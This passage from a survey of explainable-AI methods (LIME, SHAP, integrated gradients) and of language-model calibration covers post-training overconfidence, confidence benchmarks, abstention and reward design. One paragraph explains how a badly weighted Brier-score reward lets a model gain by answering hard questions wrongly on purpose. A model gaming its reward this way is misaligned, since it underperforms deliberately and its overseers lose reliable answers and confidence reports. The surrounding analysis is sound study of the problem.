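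$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2,$$

where f is the original model, g is the simple one, and π_x(z) is larger the closer copy z is to case x.

LIME's result depends on how quickly π_x falls with distance. Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of debt and income for the applicant at 92%. If the combination that differs from him in both facts gets almost no weight, LIME gives 42 points for income and 82 for debt, which are the effects of changing one fact at a time. If all four combinations get equal weight, it gives 21 and 61. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting under which the same kind of fit returns the Shapley values.

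Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts had the same pattern, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model is strongly curved even close to the case being explained, no linear explanation may be faithful there, though LIME can measure how poorly its explanation fits the model.

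Integrated gradients suits neural networks, whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed it in 2017, and Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give its formula as

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, often an all-black image, to the input x. Each feature's share is the total change in the output due to changes in that feature along the way. The shares sum to f(x) − f(x′). They depend heavily on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a share of zero, even if the model relies on its being black.

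A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would change the decision, instead of giving each input a share. The lender who refuses applicants above a 70% risk could tell the applicant that he would get the loan if the file did not list the debt, or if his income were higher. For the lender with the 45% threshold, only removing the debt would work, because a higher income would still leave his risk at 50%. This is close to what the applicant wanted to know. But many counterfactuals can be true of one case, so someone has to choose which to report, and some call for changes that a person cannot make, such as being older.

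### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose a bank records income twice, so that two inputs are always equal, and rescales them to have an average of zero. One model uses only the first copy, another uses only the second, and a third uses their average. All three make the same prediction for every applicant. For an applicant with the value 1 on both inputs, SHAP's linear shortcut gives three different attributions:

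| Model | Output | Shares, ignoring the link between inputs | Shares, using the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1 | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Second copy | 1 | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| Average of both | 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The last two columns differ in how they fill in an input that is not yet known. The marginal version of SHAP draws its value at random from the whole population, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version draws it from people who match the known inputs, so knowing one copy of an input determines the other, and the two copies split the credit. When inputs are independent, as in the bank's two-fact model, both versions give the same attributions.

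Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct one. If two inputs are identical and the model uses only the first, the conditional version still gives half the credit to the second, while the marginal version gives it none. However, the marginal version runs the model on impossible cases, such as an applicant whose two records of the same income differ.

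Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between marginal and conditional shares depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on LendingClub loans, then replaced each applicant's values with the average, one at a time, starting with the input that had the largest share. Predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal shares, so these are better for an applicant who wants to lower their predicted risk. In a simulation based on leukaemia data, 40 of 1,000 genes determined how patients responded to a drug, and the researchers identified more of the 40 using conditional shares. Conditional shares can also show bias auditors when a model's inputs stand in for a characteristic that its developers left out.

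Shapley's uniqueness result therefore gives one set of shares for each way of defining v, so it does not single out one correct explanation. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that v can be defined in many ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They want researchers to report their assumptions with every result.

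### What shares reveal about a model's behaviour

People often use attributions to infer what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large class of methods this inference has no general justification. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the shares sum to the model's output for the case minus its average output over some baseline set of cases.
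- **Linear:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one input increases near a given case, and has only the attribution to go on. Whatever rule the user follows, the theorem states that

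$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

When "rises" is the result to detect, sensitivity is the worst-case probability of recognizing a model that rises, and specificity is the worst-case probability of recognizing one that falls. A rule with 80% sensitivity can have at most 20% specificity. A user could do just as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "rises" at random 80% of the time.

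The reason is easiest to see with one input. Suppose two models use only income, and both give an applicant a 60% risk and average 40% over the population. Completeness requires income's share to be +20 points in both. But near the applicant's income, risk may fall as income rises in one model and increase in the other. With more inputs, a flexible model can still behave in any given way near the case, because its behavior elsewhere can vary to produce the required share.

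The theorem needs a "moderately rich" class of models, roughly one whose models can vary freely away from the case being explained, as neural networks can. It does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the user can then work out the weights from the shares. It is also a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by showing that, for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the share gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time on average. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing on almost all the tasks. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on images.

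Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the task exactly and then querying the model directly. Anyone with access to the model can find out whether deleting the debt would get the applicant his loan by running it once more without the debt. Other tasks need many more runs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. The method also requires access to the model, which a bank has but a refused applicant usually lacks.

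### Rankings that change with retraining

Developers retrain models often, and a new model can be just as accurate as the old one but rank its inputs differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking of them can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful:** whenever one input has a larger share than another in a model, it ranks higher.
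- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** for every pair of inputs, the ranking places one above the other.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with shares summing to an output. (The paper also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP has both.)

The copied incomes show why, because one model reads only the first copy, the other reads only the second, and each gives the larger share to the copy it reads. A complete ranking must put one copy first. If the ranking is also stable, it must put the same copy first for both models, which makes it unfaithful to one of them. The proof needs only two models that rank two inputs in opposite orders, a condition Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. Correlation alone does not guarantee this condition, because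 if one of two correlated inputs is clearly more informative, every good model may put it first.

The paper tests how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. It counts a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated inputs, three or more of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which input had the larger average share. By this measure, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable, including 40 of the 43 with 20 or more inputs. In a well-known breast cancer dataset, tumour perimeter and tumour area (both measured at their worst) have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped in 48% of comparisons.

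The 68% figure requires only one unstable pair, which may involve two inputs that hardly matter. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared 20 training runs of models with 47 inputs. The full rankings of its tree models were noisy, mainly because many inputs had shares near zero, but the top five were fairly stable. On average, two runs had 76% to 80% of their combined top-five inputs in common, compared with 38% for a neural network. The 68% is therefore evidence that some part of a ranking often depends on the random seed, but not that the main reason for a typical prediction does. If the main reasons are correlated, however, a lender that must explain a refusal could give different reasons after retraining.

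Averaging the shares over many models makes the ranking more stable. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips between correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. The order of tumour perimeter and area still flipped about 30% of the time with 25 models, and stopped flipping only with 50. If inputs are truly interchangeable, their average shares converge, so they should be ranked as tied. The averaged ranking is useful to a scientist who wants to know what models of this kind tend to rely on. But the bank scored the applicant with one model, and a tie would hide which of the two inputs that model used.

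Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The impossibility theorem itself assumes nothing beyond the Rashomon property. Other results rest on modelling axioms about how training behaves:

- the size of the imbalance between correlated inputs in boosted trees
- the equal average shares of interchangeable inputs
- the claim that every method belongs to one of two families, one unstable and the other with ties.

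A further result, about how many model queries it takes to settle a ranking, uses two axioms from statistics.

Lean checks that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but whether the axioms describe real software is an empirical question. For boosted trees, they imply that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the favoured one should appear in 5.3 times as many of the trees' splits as the other. The measured ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula got the direction of the effect right but overestimated its size.

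### A zero share for the only input that matters

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have criticized SHAP using a series of small models in which the exact Shapley values look wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives one with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0.

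Take the case where both inputs are 1, so the output is 1. Changing the second input alone would do nothing, and only a change to the first can alter the output. With all four combinations equally likely, the expected outputs are:

| Known inputs | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

The first input adds 0.25 when it comes first in the order and subtracts 0.25 when it comes second, so its share is zero. The second input adds either 0.5 or nothing, so its share is 0.25, the whole gap between the output and the average. A reader would conclude that the second input was the sole reason for the output.

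*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values are enough to fix the output. Létoffé and colleagues add similar examples with continuous outputs.

One reply is that SHAP measures something other than relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that supporters have long justified Shapley values by saying that an input with no influence gets a share of zero. That property holds in the example above, because the second input affects the output in other cases. But the converse, that a share of zero means no influence, is false. The first input raises the expected output in one order and lowers it in the other, and the two effects cancel. The critics are therefore right that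 a natural reading of SHAP's results is wrong, although its arithmetic is correct.

Their alternative keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the inputs in S are enough to fix the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, it gives the first input a share of 1 and the second a share of 0. A drawback is that it can give equal shares to inputs with unequal effects. In the bank's model, both the debt and the low income are needed to fix the applicant's score of 92%, so each gets a share of ½, although removing the debt would lower the score by 82 points and raising the income would lower it by 42. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five inputs under the two methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, a more mixed result than the "essentially no correlation" they report.

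### Explaining a complex model or using a readable one

Supporters of SHAP can accept all of these theorems. Chen and colleagues hold that marginal shares correctly describe the model they are computed from, and Caraker and colleagues agree that their own result is no criticism of SHAP in that respect. If retraining changes the shares, it is because the new model uses its inputs differently. This defence is sound for a developer who is debugging one model and knows what the shares mean, but weaker for an applicant, who would take the top input to be the thing to change. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly argues that the game-theoretic problem that Shapley values solve does not match what people use the solution for.

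In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. Rudin also argued that interpretable models need not be less accurate when the data are structured records with meaningful inputs. One of her examples was a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

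Lundberg and Lee accept part of this, writing that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But they hold that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, and this is hard to dispute for images and text. Simple models are not always readable either. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds of inputs matter.

A readable model also does not solve the problem of copied inputs. Each of the three income models is one line long, yet the reasons for the same prediction still differ between them. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds the same problem on a larger scale. When tree models and linear models make the same predictions, those predictions are often attributed to different inputs, so a developer who picks a model for its accuracy also picks the reasons people will hear. A readable model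 does show which reasons the bank used. The bank could print its two-fact model on the refusal letter in three lines: 10% with no unpaid debt, 50% with one, and 92% with one and a low income. The applicant would see that he should get the old debt taken off his file.

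## Measurements of how well models know when they are right

The bank can check its two-fact model against a few hundred loans that have ended. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, and it may be well calibrated on some subjects and badly calibrated on others.

### What post-training does to calibration

In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared image classifiers of the time with a small network from the 1990s. The newer networks were far more accurate, but their confidence had risen well above their accuracy. Language models that had only been pretrained appeared better calibrated, since the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice options were close to how often those options were right. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated in this way before post-training but lost much of that calibration afterwards.

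*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how post-training changed six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, post-training raised accuracy from 68% to 73%, but it also raised expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.22. In the smaller of the two Gemma models, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Most of the average increase came from the training rather than the chat format used with post-trained models. Without that format, ECE was still 0.13 higher than before post-training, compared with 0.16 higher with it.

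They also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer once in the model's turn of the conversation and once in the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer into the user's turn therefore reduces overconfidence without any retraining. However, the test makes this method look better than it is, because the model rates all four options for each question and three of them are always wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve the result.

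Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trace the damage to what each stage of training rewards. Pretraining, like fine-tuning on example answers, penalizes a model by −log p, where p is the probability that it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that a certain question has answer A in 70% of the training examples and answer B in the rest. A model that gives A the probability p has an average penalty of

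$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at p = 0.7. This is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so imitating examples favours calibrated probabilities. Reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward instead. If A earns a point 70% of the time and B earns one 30% of the time, the expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which keeps rising until p = 1. The usual algorithms limit how far a model can move in one update, but over many updates even a slight advantage pushes the probability towards certainty. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, has a similar effect. It rewards a model for widening the ratio between the two probabilities, whether or not either one matches a frequency.

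This argument concerns the probabilities that a model computes internally. The problem with stated confidence is simpler, because a reward for correctness alone does not depend on the confidence figure the model gives. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* places that reward at the overconfident end of its range. A reward that comes from a second model trained on human preferences may favour confidence directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reward models often scored confident responses higher, whether or not they were correct.

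Experiments support part of the explanation. Xie and colleagues further trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning on examples improved calibration, while DPO and GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning) made confidence less reliable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found GRPO about 3% more accurate than fine-tuning on examples. But GRPO left most confidence values near 1, where they had been before, so in that study it left existing overconfidence in place. Reward may not be the only cause. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues mention a 2023 analysis that attributed the problem to instruction tuning and synthetic training data.

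### Stated confidence in recent models

Users of commercial models often have no access to internal probabilities, so most recent tests have the model state its confidence as a number. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The model picked one of four options and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that its choice was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation and the exact wording of well-known books. Fifty more were about unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

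Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows those five, the two best models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column shows the Brier score each would have had by stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence on every question.

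| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
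| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The guesser's results are easier to predict than a model's. A random choice among four options is wrong three times in four, while a model that is right about 60% of the time has more uncertain outcomes. Losing to the guesser is therefore less serious than it sounds. Compared with the last column, Claude Opus 4.1's confidence was somewhat useful, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by giving one fixed number.

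ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That is true of the averages, but the two leaders tie on the Brier score to three decimals, and their ECEs differ by less than Gemini's varied from run to run. A better illustration is Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were right on about 69% of the questions, but their ECEs were 0.198 and 0.096. Within a generation, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's latest.

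Models' confidence can be much less accurate on harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested this on unsolved problems in geometric analysis. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 conjectures, each of which it thought it could settle in one or two sessions with a probability of at least 50%, and state that probability. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or had faulty statements. The model then worked on the remaining 87 for up to three weeks and solved nine, with proofs that the program Lean checked.

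| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |
| All (average 61.7%) | 87 | 9 (10.3%) |

The model solved nine of the 87 problems, whereas its stated probabilities implied about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating 50% for every problem. Yet the probabilities were somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above and five of the other 70, so a mathematician with little computing time could have used the ratings to decide where to start.

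The model's confidence might be less inflated on problems chosen by someone else, because it picked only problems that it rated above 50%, and selecting this way tends to favor problems that it overrates. The AUROC is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, some of which used the same idea. Even if the successes were independent, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

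Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested agents, which are models that use software tools, on work closer to a bank's. Six agents from different companies answered 41 questions about an invented finance and insurance archive, three times with only the relevant documents in the archive and three times with many irrelevant ones added. With the irrelevant documents present, the agents gave a confidence figure for 167 of their wrong answers, and 120 of those figures (72%) were above 80.

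That share depends on the grading. The original grader, a program that looked for the expected wording, rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Under a provisional regrading, the share falls to about 50%. The share is a poor measure of calibration under any grading, because an agent that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet all its wrong answers have stated confidence above 80%.

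A more useful measure is how often high-confidence answers were right. With the full archive and the original grading, GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers. Its confidence in them averaged 98%, but 81% were right. Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence in 81 answers, with an average of 94%, and 89% were right. The strict grader probably makes both gaps between confidence and accuracy look larger than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated nearly the same confidence for almost every answer, so a reader could not use it to choose which answers to check.

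Models can also be underconfident. In Lee (2026), *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models matched three short texts to the ages and sexes of their writers. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%. The study used only three texts, so it is weak evidence about other tasks, but it shows that no single correction would suit every model.

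### Abstention is not calibration

Other benchmarks let a model decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built one for Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and the models have no search tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. If a model gets c of N questions right and i wrong, and the rest are partly right or unanswered, then

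$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{N},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{N},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{N-c}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first at its highest reasoning setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of wrong answers, so of every 100 questions it got

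- 79 right
- 79 − 67 = 12 wrong
- 100 − 79 − 12 = 9 partly right or unanswered.

Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding). Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

When Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time, while the Gemini models almost never do. Fable still has the higher net score. The Gemini models score no higher than the third-best entry, another setting of Fable 5.2, which scores 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, their accuracy can therefore be at most about 66%, so they leave roughly a third of the questions or more without a full answer. A low hallucination rate doesn't show wide knowledge, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero, and the next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B.

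Nor does the rate measure calibration. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, with 95% confidence on 80 questions and 60% on another 20:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 76 |
| Answers only at 95% | 76 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 72 |

The model has the same knowledge and calibration in both rows but answers more often in one. Answering at 60% confidence raises the net score because a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes answering worthwhile at any confidence above 50%. Abstention shows only whether the model's confidence was above or below a cutoff, so a model can decline many questions and still be badly overconfident on those it answers.

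The benchmark's history suggests that models have gained more in knowledge than in caution. When it began in late 2025, the leader was Claude 4.1 Opus, with an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. A year later, the leader's accuracy is more than twice as high, even though the easiest questions have been removed, but its hallucination rate is no lower. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%), so the net score did not change. The Gemini 4 models show that a developer can choose a much more cautious policy, but they don't show how many correct answers are lost as a result.

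### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The cheapest repairs leave the model alone and adjust its figures. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, an overview of the field, list temperature scaling and isotonic regression among the standard ones. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores z that a network computes for its possible answers by one number, T, before turning them into probabilities:

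$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together and leaves the top answer unchanged. Developers choose T using a set of cases with known outcomes. Guo and colleagues found that this method often worked better on their image classifiers than more complex ones.

A single temperature can correct only one pattern of error. For the invented bank, a temperature of 3.9 would fix the top row by lowering 92% to 65%. But it would leave the 50% row unchanged, when the true figure was 40%, and raise the 10% row, which was already right, to 36%.

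Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the observed frequency near that score, and its only constraint is that a higher score never gets a lower probability. For the bank it would give 10%, 40% and 65%, the same corrected figures as before. It needs more data, because a frequency based on 20 loans may be far from the true rate.

For language models, the larger difficulty is that a confidence correction that suits one task may not suit the next. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 81% of the finance questions where its stated confidence was about 98%, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra succeeded on 38% of the conjectures where its stated confidence was about 83%. Such a correction also can't make a model better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones.

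### Getting a better signal

Other methods are meant to separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply. One is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten have the same meaning, the confidence might be 80%. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Sampling takes several times as much computation as producing a single answer, and it fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Xie and colleagues note that reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it concentrates probability on fewer answers.

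Their own method needs only one extra step. They ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the internal probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

For multiple-choice tasks, the confidence scores come directly from the probabilities of the options. Across seven tasks, five open models had average AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.81, but most were poorly calibrated.

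Fine-tuning then improved both properties. For Qwen3-4B, average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The choice of training examples mattered. Training on the published solutions to a set of school mathematics problems cut accuracy on that task from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. On trivia questions, the model could get 95% of the possible gain in accuracy with 58% of the searches by looking up documents only when its confidence was low.

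Reinforcement learning can also repair the damage if the reward includes a proper scoring rule. The usual choice is correctness minus the Brier score, and the balance between the two parts matters. With a weight k on the Brier score, an honest model that has a probability p of being right expects a reward of

$$p - k\,p(1-p).$$

A model that deliberately answers wrongly with zero confidence gets a reward of zero. If the calibration penalty's weight, k, is 2, trying to answer correctly and reporting confidence honestly gives a lower expected reward whenever the chance of being right, p, is below 50%. The model therefore scores better on hard questions by answering wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that a weight of 1 or less avoids this problem.

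Even with the right reward, training may fix the average without improving the ranking. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with correctness minus the Brier score. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The cause was that the model hardly ever tried a low figure. Before training, fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 50%, even among wrong answers. The update that training makes to a confidence value i is

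$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where π_i is the probability that the model states that value, η_i is the raw score behind π_i, u_i is the expected reward for stating the value, and J is the average reward. If the model states "30%" once in a thousand attempts, the update is tiny however good the reward would be. After training, the model's success rate was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

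Wang and colleagues address this by teaching the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the question's success rate and that response's result (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 40% of the time, right responses get a target of 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average target is still 40%. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses at each target. This stage improved both calibration and ranking ability with all five versions of reinforcement learning they tried, while accuracy stayed similar.

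### The cost of weak ranking ability

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that ranking ability is harder to improve and limits what abstention can achieve. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25% of questions and calculated how many right answers it would have to withhold to reduce its errors to 5%.

| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
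|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | under 5% |

At an AUROC of 0.71, only 36 of the 75 right answers in every 100 would remain. Good calibration does not prevent this loss, because right and wrong answers often have the same confidence, so any cutoff removes both. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy, for example, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Yona and colleagues suggest that developers let their models guess because they are unwilling to lose so many right answers.

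Yona and colleagues say it is a conjecture that models cannot do much better, and several of the published figures come from models as old as GPT-4. Later results are somewhat more encouraging but do not overturn the argument, because they are still well short of an AUROC of 0.95. The consistency check that removed two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86, if confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width. Qwen3-4B reached 0.879 after fine-tuning, but some of the tasks it was tested on were easier than recalling rare facts.

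Yona and colleagues prefer that a model hedge its doubtful answers rather than withhold them. The hedge should reflect whether the model would give the same answer if asked again, which it can in principle detect without knowing the correct answer. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would still sound sure. In the simulated case, a user would see all 75 right answers, but 39 of them would have the same warning as most of the wrong ones. The user would have to tell those right and wrong answers apart, which the model could not do.

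## Tests of explanations against known causes

A bank can check its predictions of default against what borrowers later do, but those outcomes do not show why the model produced a particular score. Researchers who test explanations therefore often plant a cause themselves. For example, the bank could add a meaningless branch code to the files of past defaulters and train a new model on its loan records. If adding the code to other applicants' files then raised their scores, the code would be a true reason for those scores, and a faithful explanation would have to show it.

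### Image classifiers

An early kind of test instead removed the cause. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, examined tools that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlights before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorize, and compared its highlights with those from a network trained on the real labels. Highlights that stay the same under either change cannot be showing what the network learned.

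Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed the test because their highlights hardly changed even when every weight was random. The highlights looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes with each pixel, passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Almost as soon as the randomizing began, whether a pixel's share was positive or negative bore no relation to its original sign, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so a person could easily have mistaken the picture for a sensible explanation.

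*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a saliency method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passes too when the images contain several objects and only one of them determines the label. Passing also proves little, because a method's highlights can change with the model and still be wrong.

In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on cues planted in the images: a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The network trained with the tag estimated age groups from X-rays of hands, and every training X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag, "MGH". To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other age groups. They counted a network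 as relying on the tag if more than 85% of these switched to "pre-puberty", and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each planted cue.

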